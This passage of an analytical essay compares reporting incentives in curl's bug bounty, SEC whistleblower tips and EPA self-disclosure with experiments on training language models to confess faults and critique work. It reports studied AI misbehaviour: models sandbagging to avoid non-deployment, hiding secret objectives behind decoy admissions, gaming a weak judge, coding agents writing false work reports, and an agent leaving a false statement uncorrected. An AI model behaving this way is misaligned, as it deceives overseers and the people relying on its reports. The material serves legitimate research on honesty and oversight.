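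Stenberg also considered charging for reports, the remedy Takáts proposed for banks. He rejected it for the time being because international payments and refunds would create more work, and some people who had found real flaws wouldn't pay. A reader who commented on Brockmeier's article suggested a $10 fee and a $20 reward for each accepted report. With those amounts, a report is worth sending only if it has at least a 50% chance of acceptance. Even in the bounty's good years, only about 15% of reports were accepted as vulnerabilities, so the fee could also have discouraged many of the people who found real vulnerabilities.

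### AI scans and the word "confirmed"

Companies that sell AI tools have also scanned curl's code. A long list of finds is good advertising for them, though they aren't seeking a bounty. By October 2025 the curl team had worked through 809 possible problems from two tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% of these, or roughly 120, were real and led to corrections, according to *Daniel's week* of October 17, 2025.

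In May 2026 the curl team received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. On the blog page *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg found it amusing that an AI would call its own findings confirmed.

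He was much happier with the rest of the scan, which described about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives. The mistakes Mythos reported in the code were usually real, but it was poor at identifying which ones mattered for security. The one-in-five rate is very uncertain because it is based on only five claimed vulnerabilities.

A larger scan suggests the same pattern. On November 5, 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for important open-source projects, emailed the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 low and one medium. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs and one to be wrong.

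| Scan | Problems listed | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the tools. The June list, by an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, also contained problems of other kinds, and each new scan examined code that earlier ones had helped to correct. In autumn 2026 the team also tightened its criteria for even a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the scanner's 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

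In the November scan, 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities, but 91% were real bugs of some kind. A developer of such a tool could therefore advertise either figure as its success rate. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings from its wider effort, Project Glasswing, are true positives. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, questions that figure in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public register, or 28% in total. A duplicate may describe a real flaw, but maintainers learn nothing new from it and still spend time reading it.

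Most of the checking has moved from the company to the people who receive the reports. In October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, and had sent nearly 5,000 unverified ones to maintainers who had asked for them. Findings from OSS Scanner also go out without human review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). This can be sensible when a team has volunteered, as curl's had, but someone at curl must check each finding, while finding the flaws takes Anthropic's staff little time.

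Scans also provide rare evidence about recall. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days the company AISLE, which makes the Aisle tool, had sent 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort works for AISLE and chose a flattering comparison. Still, if six real vulnerabilities remained, the other two tools' empty results did not prove that the code was safe. Nobody knows how many more AISLE missed, so its count gives only an upper limit on the recall of the earlier scans.

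### Thousands of tips from two people

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, offers much larger rewards. Since 2011 it has paid people between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In the 2024 fiscal year it awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, an average of over $5 million each. At that average, even a tip with a 1 in 50,000 chance of an award would be worth filing for someone who values the time spent on the form at $100.

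The SEC's annual reports show a steep rise in tips.

| Fiscal year | Tips received |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,001 |
| 2014 | 3,620 |
| 2016 | 4,218 |
| 2018 | 5,282 |
| 2020 | 6,911 |
| 2021 | 12,210 |
| 2022 | 12,322 |
| 2023 | 18,354 |
| 2024 | 24,980 |

Two people filed more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024, over half the total. Without them, the total would have been below 11,000, lower than in 2021 or 2022. The doubling between 2022 and 2024 is therefore poor evidence that more people were reporting, or that the rewards had made people in general less careful. Prolific filers may have inflated earlier totals too.

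The near-doubling between 2020 and 2021 is harder to explain. The SEC had just made a record award of $114 million, which attracted a lot of publicity. Many people were working from home during the pandemic and may have found it easier to report an employer from there. There may also have been more fraud to report, since share prices and cryptocurrencies were booming.

Award figures don't show how many tips were useful. The SEC paid only 47 people in the year it received almost 25,000 tips, but cases take years, so most of those awards were for much older tips. The SEC also pays nothing for a tip that helps in a case ending with a penalty below $1 million.

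In 2020 the SEC adopted a rule that lets it permanently bar anyone who has filed three frivolous applications for an award, and it has since barred people who had filed hundreds. These applications are separate from tips. People apply for an award after the SEC has announced a successful case, and a frivolous applicant claims credit for a case that their information had nothing to do with. Staff have to deal with these claims before they can pay the real informants. The rule gives nobody a direct reason to send fewer tips, so it would not by itself have stopped the two people who filed 14,000 of them.

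Those 14,000 tips may have done less harm than one would expect from their number, because staff can group tips from the same person and deal with them together. At curl, by contrast, banned reporters could return under new names. The SEC does allow anonymous tips, but an anonymous informant who wants an award needs a lawyer. Many lawyers who take such cases earn a share of the award, so they have good reason to turn away weak cases. This works somewhat like a filing fee that is higher for weaker tips, though it may also exclude people with good information about smaller frauds.

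### Companies that report their own violations

Leniency rewards people for reporting themselves. Since the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that discover a violation through systematic checks, report it promptly and correct it. Companies that meet every condition except systematic checks get a 75% reduction in the punitive part. The EPA can still recover any money a company saved by breaking the rules.

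The policy lowers K in the earlier formula, which is what a company loses by admitting a fault, but it does so most reliably for small faults. A company that admits to filing a chemical inventory late has little to lose once the EPA waives the fine. One that admits to polluting a river may still have to pay for the clean-up, face lawsuits from neighbours and explain itself to the press. A self-interested company might therefore report the late filing and keep quiet about the pollution.

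In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through its usual enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Disclosures were more likely to concern failures to report or keep records, and less likely to concern actual emissions. The EPA had cited the number of disclosures as a sign of success, but this comparison is a good reason not to judge the policy by that number.

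The pattern is what token confessions would produce, but it doesn't prove that companies were making them, because the policy's conditions exclude many serious cases. A company can't use the policy for a repeated violation or one that caused serious actual harm. It also gets no credit for finding a violation through monitoring that the law already requires. Many factories have to measure their chimney emissions, so an excess they discover this way doesn't qualify. The leniency program would therefore contain few emissions cases even if every company were honest.

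Inspectors don't see a representative sample of violations either. They tend to visit places where they expect trouble, and they may settle a missing form with a phone call instead of a formal case. Suppose companies have 90 paperwork violations and 10 illegal emissions, and they disclose all 100, so 90% of the disclosures concern paperwork. If inspectors at similar companies bring cases over all 10 emissions but only 10 of the paperwork violations, paperwork makes up 50% of their cases. The disclosed violations then look much more trivial than the inspectors' cases, even though the companies disclosed everything.

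Missing forms are also easier to find than leaks. A company lawyer can check the files against a list of legal duties in an afternoon, and the same mistake often recurs at every site. In 1998 the telephone company GTE settled with the EPA over hundreds of violations at more than 300 sites, most of them failures to plan for spills or notify the authorities about stored chemicals. A few disclosures like this can mean that most of the violations in a count are paperwork violations.

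Inspecting the companies that disclosed would give better evidence of concealment, and research by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel comes closer to this. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been the target of enforcement. This fits the formula, since a company that has just been inspected probably expects a higher chance of discovery, d. It also suggests that leniency alone isn't the main reason some companies come forward.

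In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had disclosed violations, which is the response the theory of token confessions depends on. But the facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified on average.

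Lighter enforcement makes the compliance result less certain, because inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations. The improvement in environmental performance is therefore more persuasive evidence. But an average can hide a minority of companies that admitted something small to avoid attention. The EPA could estimate the size of that minority by inspecting a random sample of disclosing facilities without warning and comparing the violations it finds with those they had disclosed.

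## Experiments on language models trained to report their own faults

A company that admits a violation can lose money and damage its reputation, even under the EPA's leniency policy. OpenAI's confession training is meant to let a model admit faults without penalty. OpenAI's researchers can also test the model on tasks where they know which fault to look for, so they can count many unreported faults of the kind an environmental regulator never learns about.

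### A separate report with its own reward

OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons in text before it answers. The model first answers the user as usual. A message from the developer then prompts it for a confession about that answer. The model lists the instructions and constraints that the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and reports whether the answer met each one. It also lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

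The answer and the confession each earn a reward during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The answer's reward depends on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A separate judge (a model that scores another model's output) checks whether the confession lists all the objectives, assesses compliance accurately and covers the uncertainties, and this score affects only the confession. A model that cheats on a programming test therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, and earns more by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line, except that the wrongdoer can turn himself in and still keep the gains.

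This design reduces K, the penalty for admitting a fault in the earlier formula, to zero. Any reward for admissions would then also reward invented ones, unless the judge catches them. The judge usually has to do this without a record of what really happened because, as OpenAI explains, developers who knew which answers broke the rules could penalise those answers directly and wouldn't need a confession.

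### Why admitting should be easier than lying

Barak and colleagues argue that a model won't learn to fool a judge that can make mistakes, because telling the truth is the easier way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking them then earns more on average. In its confession, the model could deny the trick and fool the judge 50% of the time, or it could point to the lines of code that cheat, which is easy to do and easy to verify. The honest confession earns more as long as it convinces the judge more than half the time.

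The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to see. If the judge accepts 98% of honest admissions and half of false denials, admitting has an advantage of 48 percentage points. If the judge accepts 97% of false denials, the advantage shrinks to one point, and if it accepts 99%, lying is rewarded more often. Developers most need confessions for well-hidden faults, which a judge is least likely to find without help.

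The argument also compares only admitting a fault with denying it, but a confession also involves choosing which doubtful faults to mention. Suppose the model thinks there is a 20% chance that it broke each of five minor style rules. If it admits to all five, on average one admission will be true and four will be false alarms. If missed faults and false admissions are penalized equally, the model should report only faults it thinks are more than 50% likely, so it should leave all five out. But a judge may find it hard to prove that an admission such as "the tone may have been too formal" is false. If the judge catches false admissions only a fifth as often as missed faults, the reporting threshold drops to about 17%, and the model does best to admit to all five.

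The argument also does not show which faults the model will admit. A model that has cheated on the tests could confess only to a badly named variable and a missing comment, with good evidence for both. Both statements would be true and easy to verify, so the ease of telling the truth favors this token confession as much as a full one. The judge's completeness score should count against it, but only if the judge detects the cheating.

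### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that differed from its training tasks and were designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and similar misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved and then did not confess in 4.4% of cases.

OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, but recall depends on the share of failures that went unconfessed, which is larger. The model left about 9% of its failures unconfessed if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in only a tenth of them. The figure is also an average over tests with different rates of misbehavior, so it can't be converted into a single recall figure.

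Another experiment tested whether a model would learn to exploit a weak judge. The tasks set the number of words in each sentence, for example by asking for a letter that alternates between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted its answers more and more often. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

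Barak and colleagues write that the model's confessions were also highly accurate when the answer did meet the word limits, so it wasn't simply admitting failure every time. This is some of the best evidence that confession training need not lead to false alarms, but the task suits the theory unusually well. The model can count the words in a sentence and report the number, and a judge that overlooked the mistake can recognise it once somebody points it out. The task also had only one obvious fault to admit, so it could not show whether the model would confess a minor fault instead of a serious one.

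In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. For each test, another judge checked for one specific kind of misbehavior and recorded whether the confession admitted it, denied it, expressed doubt about it or didn't mention it.

When the misbehavior had occurred, training made the model more likely to say that the misbehavior had caused its answer to fail an objective. Before training, the model had more often said it was unsure whether the misbehavior had occurred, so training seems to have reduced hedging. When the misbehavior had not occurred, training made little difference. Even before training, the model usually either correctly denied the misbehavior or didn't mention it.

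### Honest or merely thorough?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that OpenAI's confession training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. The model already confessed fairly well beforehand, and the training tasks gave it no particular reason to lie in its confessions. Marks argues that training on honest answers reduces lying only where the model would otherwise have lied. He thinks the model probably became more thorough, or generally better at writing confessions.

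A thorough confession is still useful, because many faults are oversights that a careful check will catch. But a model that has learned only to check carefully might not admit faults it has a reason to hide, and it might list more faults that don't exist.

Marks first suspected that the model had only learned to write what the training judge scored highly. Gabriel Wu, who worked on the method at OpenAI, replied that the tests used different instructions. The training judge scored how accurate the report was in general, whereas the test judge decided whether it admitted one specific misbehavior. Marks accepted this and withdrew the explanation.

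But Wu also described a way the problem could persist. Longer confessions tended to score higher with the training judge, though this may be only a correlation, so the model might have learned to write at length. A longer confession contains more sentences that the test judge could classify as an admission. If this were happening, false alarms should also rise, and Wu said they did, slightly, on some of the tests. The paper did not include these figures.

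The January comparison is more reassuring, but it doesn't contradict Wu. It covers a newer training run and combines all the tests, so averaging could hide a small increase on a few of them. For each test, both results also count false admissions of only one fault. If a test looks for deliberate wrong answers, a confession that denies them but wrongly admits to three lapses of style counts as correct.

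Those other false admissions could add up. Suppose a model reports on 15 objectives in each confession and wrongly admits to failing each one 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, 26% of confessions about flawless answers will contain at least one false admission. A developer who investigates every admission would therefore face false alarms much more often than the 2% suggests.

Wu offered the weak-judge experiment as evidence of real honesty, since the model learned both to deceive the judge in its answers and to admit doing so. Marks replied that the experiment lacked a comparison with a model that learned the same trick without confession training. The OpenAI researchers had not run one. They expected such a model to confess less accurately, while Marks expected no decline and thought it might even become better at recognising its own tricks. He based this on unpublished experiments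 in a similar setting, so the question remained unsettled. Wu also questioned how much it matters whether a model is becoming more honest or trying harder to find out whether it failed, because the two are arguably close.

Marks wanted tests in which the untrained model lies when asked about its behavior. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) partly met this aim in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, a study to which Marks contributed. They studied existing Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly and so appear to know the truth.

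The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on honest answers and admissions about unrelated subjects. This was among the most reliable ways to make them more truthful, though no method eliminated false answers. But when asked to classify their own answers, the censored models were already almost as good as an uncensored model at identifying the false ones. This supports Marks's point that a model can mislead in its answer and still be honest when asked a follow-up question. In that case, confession training has little dishonesty to remove.

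### Training on planted mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each of which appeared twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a false one. In both versions, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly, admitting when it was false. Li and colleagues call this *self-report fine-tuning*.

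The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was also tested on much more complicated tasks. In one of these, the model had to book flights for people attending a conference, with secret instructions to use only American Airlines, even though that cost far more, and not to reveal this to anyone. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it. In control runs without secret instructions, the fine-tuned model falsely admitted to a hidden objective only 0–1% of the time.

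Half of the training examples taught the model to stand by a correct answer, so training discouraged false admissions as much as false denials. This balance probably helps explain the low rate of false admissions. The test was also easier than many real cases because the secret instructions were in the model's context, whereas a bad habit acquired in training would not be written there.

Half the runs in Li and colleagues' experiment had a hidden objective. If only one run in 1,000 had one, a false-admission rate of 1% would bring precision down to about 9%.

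The method also made the models less accurate. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li gave the fine-tuned models factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. A model trained with the original recipe got 43% wrong, and one trained with a re-created version got 48% wrong. The training had taught the model to give false answers half the time, which increased the number of errors it could report.

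This is hard to avoid, because the method doesn't work if the model gives only correct answers in training. Chaurasia and colleagues instead tried training the model on its own real mistakes. Its error rate on questions it had known the answers to was then only 11%. That is close to the original GPT-4.1's rate, which they give as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another. But the model was much worse at admitting hidden objectives. When it was instructed to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, its confessions distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than the original model's did.

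The researchers also checked how often the models would reject wrong answers to new questions. Both fine-tuned models rejected 89% of the wrong answers that they would never have given. Of the kind they did give, the model trained on its own mistakes rejected 47%, and the model trained on supplied mistakes rejected only 27%. So after the training that worked best for hidden objectives, the model still did not admit most of its ordinary mistakes. A tester who measured recall with planted mistakes would have concluded that the model admits nearly nine in ten of its mistakes.

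A model may believe its own wrong answers, so these misses need not be dishonest. The results also come from a single model, mostly with one training run per version, so repeating the experiment could give different results.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a way to prevent this kind of damage. It trains the honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of additional weights that developers switch off while the model does its normal work, so the adapter can't make the model's answers worse. OpenAI's method separates the rewards for answers and confessions but trains the same weights on both, so learning to confess could in principle also change the answers.

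### False confessions without a reward

Some models confess to faults they don't have even when nobody has rewarded them for confessing. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined this at the UK's AI Security Institute. They took four behaviors from *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. They asked three ordinary models that hadn't been given these behaviors 40 questions about each behavior.

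| False confessions out of 40 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations | 8 (20%) | 1 (2.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Secretly favoring animal welfare | 8 (20%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Flattering certain researchers | 8 (20%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Promoting itself | 7 (17.5%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |

Llama made false confessions without being rewarded for confessing, so its results don't show that such rewards cause them. Because false confessions can occur without the reward, developers need to measure their rate before training as well as after it. A rate of 20% after training might be no higher than Llama's original rate, but it would be much higher than Qwen's.

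Llama's other answers suggest that it understands itself poorly. It said that it had a hidden objective but not a secret one. It also falsely answered yes to three of 11 questions about *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made no such mistakes.

False confessions also seem to depend on how the model is asked. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a similar model that had no hidden behavior, then asked it general questions such as what made it different from other assistants. For 12 of AuditBench's 14 behaviors, it falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time, even when instructions strongly encouraged it to disclose any hidden behavior. Those 12 include three of the four behaviors that Llama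 falsely confessed to 20% of the time or slightly less in Cooney and colleagues' test.

A question that names a fault may lead the model to agree, whereas a general question requires it to think of the fault on its own. The studies also used different instructions and scoring methods, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, OpenAI's confessions may produce fewer false alarms than a questionnaire would, because the model lists the objectives itself.

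General questions can still produce false confessions. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiment, the rate of false confessions reached 16.5% for the other two behaviors. When pressed to name a goal, the model often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, which happened to resemble these behaviors. It had already done this 9% and 6.5% of the time before the imitation training, so the request seems to have caused much of the problem. The 16.5% was also the highest value among 35 versions saved during training, and the typical rate was lower.

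Training can increase false alarms when every example contains something to admit. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave many copies of a model different behaviors, then trained one adapter to make each copy describe its own. The adapter could then help other models describe behaviors that weren't in its training examples, but it also produced many false alarms. When the researchers attached it to the original model, that model often reported behaviors from the training examples that it didn't have.

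Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage of training that rewarded accurate descriptions over plausible but wrong ones. The reports became more accurate, but false alarms remained frequent. With an adapter that had been through both stages, two models trained to sandbag claimed some form of sandbagging in 33% of their responses, while models that did not sandbag claimed it in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such claim raises the probability that a model is sandbagging only from 10% to about 19%. Asking repeatedly would help, unless the false claims keep coming from the same few models.

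By contrast, Li and colleagues trained their model on balanced examples, so it practised saying that nothing was wrong. Their test was very different and much easier, so the balance can't fully explain the lower rate.

False admissions do more harm when developers use them to penalise the answer, a practice OpenAI avoids. In *hacktrace* (2026), a model that wrote code lost reward during training when its self-report pointed to cheating. Honest solutions that passed the tests had an average self-report score of 0.30, which reduced their reward by 0.6 points. A detector trained to recognise cheating scored the same solutions at only 0.007.

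Cheating nevertheless fell to about 1% with either method. Late in training, the model produced honest passing solutions in 16.8% of attempts with the self-report penalty and 21.5% with the detector, a difference that could be due to chance. The false admissions caused honest work to be penalised, but the experiment doesn't show that this made the final model worse.

### Small admissions and missing motives

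There is little evidence on token confessions by language models. None of these experiments rewarded a model for admissions and let it choose between admitting a small fault and a serious one. The closest result from OpenAI's confession training comes from a test of sandbagging. The model learns that the developer will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, and it sometimes answers questions wrongly on purpose.

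Training appeared to make the confessions in this test worse. Barak and colleagues read the cases that counted as misses and found that the model had usually admitted giving wrong answers but had not said that it did so to stay below the limit. The motive matters to a developer because wrong answers alone suggest that the model needs to learn more, while deliberately wrong answers mean that the test has underestimated the model and that it will mislead its developer to avoid a consequence.

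Like the partial confessions in the coin-toss experiment, these admissions cover only part of the main fault. The omission could be innocent, because OpenAI asks the model which objectives it failed to meet, and a model can answer that correctly without explaining why it failed. Barak and colleagues call the cases borderline.

OpenAI also looked for intentional omissions among the failed confessions and found none. Wu reported the same result for the model before confession training. This is reassuring, but the search could have missed a clever omission, because it would look like confusion. Intentional omissions could also be too rare to have turned up. If researchers examined, say, 100 failed confessions and found none, the true share could plausibly still be as high as 3%. And if Marks is right that the tests gave the model little reason to lie in its confession, they were poorly suited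 to finding intentional omissions.

OpenAI's tests would have counted a token confession as a miss. Wu explained that admitting to an improper tone would earn no credit in a test for sandbagging. The training judge, however, had only general instructions to score accuracy, so it might reward an accurate confession about tone if it failed to detect the sandbagging. Nobody has shown that a model learned to exploit this weakness in the design.

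Li and colleagues ran a test close to one of token confessions, but they told the model what to hide instead of rewarding it for admissions. In some runs they also gave it an innocent decoy objective, which it could mention if it let slip that it had a secret one. The fine-tuned model used the decoy in 10–32% of interrogations. In three of the four tasks, the decoy made no difference to how much the model revealed about the real objective. So a language model can use a harmless admission to hide a real objective when its instructions suggest it, and training can make this less effective.

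Even without a decoy, the fine-tuned model could admit to a secret objective without saying what it was, so an auditor would need to ask follow-up questions. These recovered all of the details in one task but only 28% in another. More open-ended questions led to more denials.

Shenoy and colleagues found a larger gap between admitting minor faults and admitting the main one. They attached their adapter to a model whose developers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. The model had learned 52 habits that reward models supposedly favored, and it had also learned to conceal its objective. It admitted 16 of these habits with the adapter and two without it. However, in 100 responses it never said that it was trying to get high scores.

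Counting admissions would make this look like a great success, even though the one fact that explains all 16 habits is missing. The omission may be due to the adapter's training, which covered reporting one behavior per model but not explaining what several behaviors have in common. The choice of training examples also affected reports in another of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments, where adding models with harmless roles reduced the average rate at which models with troubling behaviors described those behaviors from 40.5% to 25.6%.

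A similar model, also trained to exploit such biases, gave stranger answers when Cooney and colleagues questioned it without an adapter. It falsely denied having been trained to exploit reward models and falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. Such an alarming claim would make a poor token confession, but an investigator who took it seriously would still have spent time on an invented fault while the real one stayed hidden.

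A confession in a fixed format can also omit problems. Barak and colleagues gave an AI monitor either a model's confession or the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The monitor did worse with the confession in many tests, several of which asked whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. A list of instructions followed or broken has no obvious place to report such an influence. The researchers acknowledge that a model might answer their questions honestly but not reveal problems they didn't know to ask about.

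An honest admission may also reach only some of the people who need it. In a transcript in *Trilemma* (2026), an AI agent represents an employee called Alice in a discussion about who should do which job. The agent tells the group that Alice has never handled a staged rollout (a gradual software release), although she has said she has done two. It notices the mistake at once and later tells Alice. But it doesn't correct the false statement in the group's channel, explaining that a correction might have put Alice back on the job she was avoiding. A colleague then cites the false claim as a reason not to give her that job.

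This is only one transcript, and the agent had no confession reward. A judge who saw only the agent's report to Alice might reasonably give that report full marks for honesty, even though the colleagues who had relied on the false statement would still believe it.

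## Experiments on language models rewarded for finding faults or stating doubt

Developers also train models to report problems in work that isn't their own. A *critic* is a language model that reads another model's answer and lists its faults. Rewarding a critic for each fault it lists gives it an incentive to pad the list, just as paying an inspector per defect would. Similarly, a model rewarded for answering "I don't know" may do so too often.

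### A critic trained on planted bugs

In an early example, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) trained OpenAI's CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to keep the bugs difficult by checking that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

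The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it left out anything serious, whether it contained invented bugs or *nitpicks* (trivial complaints), and how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained a second model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

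Planting bugs made the critiques easier to judge, because a contractor who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't easily tell whether a critique has missed a bug or invented one. With unaltered code, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse. But most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a bug, so it had little practice at concluding that a program had none.

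CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported many more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs than they did, though fewer than ChatGPT.

### More complaints, more bugs

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to include a nitpick. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between precision and recall.

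The researchers used a search procedure that lets users choose a point on this trade-off after training. The critic repeatedly quotes passages of the code and comments on them until it has 28 candidate critiques. The procedure gives each candidate a quality score plus a bonus for every passage it criticises, then selects the one with the highest total. Suppose a critique of two passages has a quality score of 5.0 and a critique of four passages has 4.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the procedure selects the shorter critique, by 5.2 to 4.8, but with a bonus of 0.5 it selects the longer one, by 6.4 to 6.0. The four settings the researchers tried produced critiques of two to five passages on average.

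McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting was best. To find out, they would have had to train a separate system on the critiques from each setting, which was too expensive.

Human contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques did better than CriticGPT alone at every setting. They often deleted comments and occasionally added some. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented ones.

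The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Contractors who re-rated such answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and the critique may have swayed the contractors. About three quarters of CriticGPT's reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

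### Criticism that damages sound work

An AI system that revises its work in response to a false criticism might break something that was right. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates this. With a weak critic, a correct solution stays correct after revision 70% of the time, and a wrong one becomes correct 15% of the time. If half the solutions start out correct, only 42.5% are correct after one round. Revision with this critic lowers the share of correct solutions whenever more than a third start out correct. With a strong critic, the rates are 90% and 30%, and the share rises from half to 60%. The researchers assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but the simulation shows how the harm from false alarms can outweigh the benefit of valid criticism.

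*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests AI agents by falsely accusing them of mistakes in correct work. In one kind of test, the agent can't access the evidence that would refute the accusation, so it should leave its work unchanged and ask for that evidence. The researchers record whether it accepts the blame and changes the work, then run a fixed series of events to see what fails as a result.

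Some newer training methods give models a reason to leave correct work alone. In *ReCrit* (2026), a model gains 1 point for correcting a wrong solution on its second look and loses 1 point for making a correct solution wrong. It gains 0.6 if a correct solution stays correct and loses 0.1 if a wrong one stays wrong. If revising always fixes a wrong solution and always breaks a correct one, the model gets the best average score by revising only when it is at least 59% sure that the solution is wrong. Without the 0.6-point reward, that threshold would be 48%. With the reward, the threshold rises to 74% if revisions fix only half of the wrong solutions.

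Another approach is to include sound work in the training data, as *DeepCritic* (2025) does with solutions to maths problems. A solution can have a correct final answer but still contain wrong steps, so the researchers had a model continue each solution several times from every step. They labelled a solution sound only if, for every step, more than half of the continuations reached the right answer.

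A critic's overall score is a poor measure of how often it raises false alarms. The stronger version of *RefCritic* (2025) averaged 77 on ProcessBench, a test of locating errors in solutions. Its output grew from about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) during training. A developer would still need to know how often it criticises a sound solution.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives more informative figures for an AI checker called FaithDetector. The researchers found false claims in 37% of 435 reports that coding agents had written about their own work. One agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but users had to click a "Load more" button. FaithDetector's precision was 91% and its recall 87%, compared with 79% and 60% for a simpler checker. For every 100 false claims, FaithDetector would find 87 and raise about 9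 false alarms, while the simpler checker would find 60 and raise about 16. Changing only the reporting threshold would normally improve either precision or recall and worsen the other. FaithDetector did better on both, so it must be better at telling true claims from false ones.

### A price for wrong answers

A model can also report doubt about its own answer, but most tests don't reward this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

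They propose that each question should state a *confidence target* t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. (In the earlier threshold formula, this corresponds to R = 1, L = 0 and C = t/(1 − t).)

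| Confidence target | Cost of a mistake | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The preprint gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

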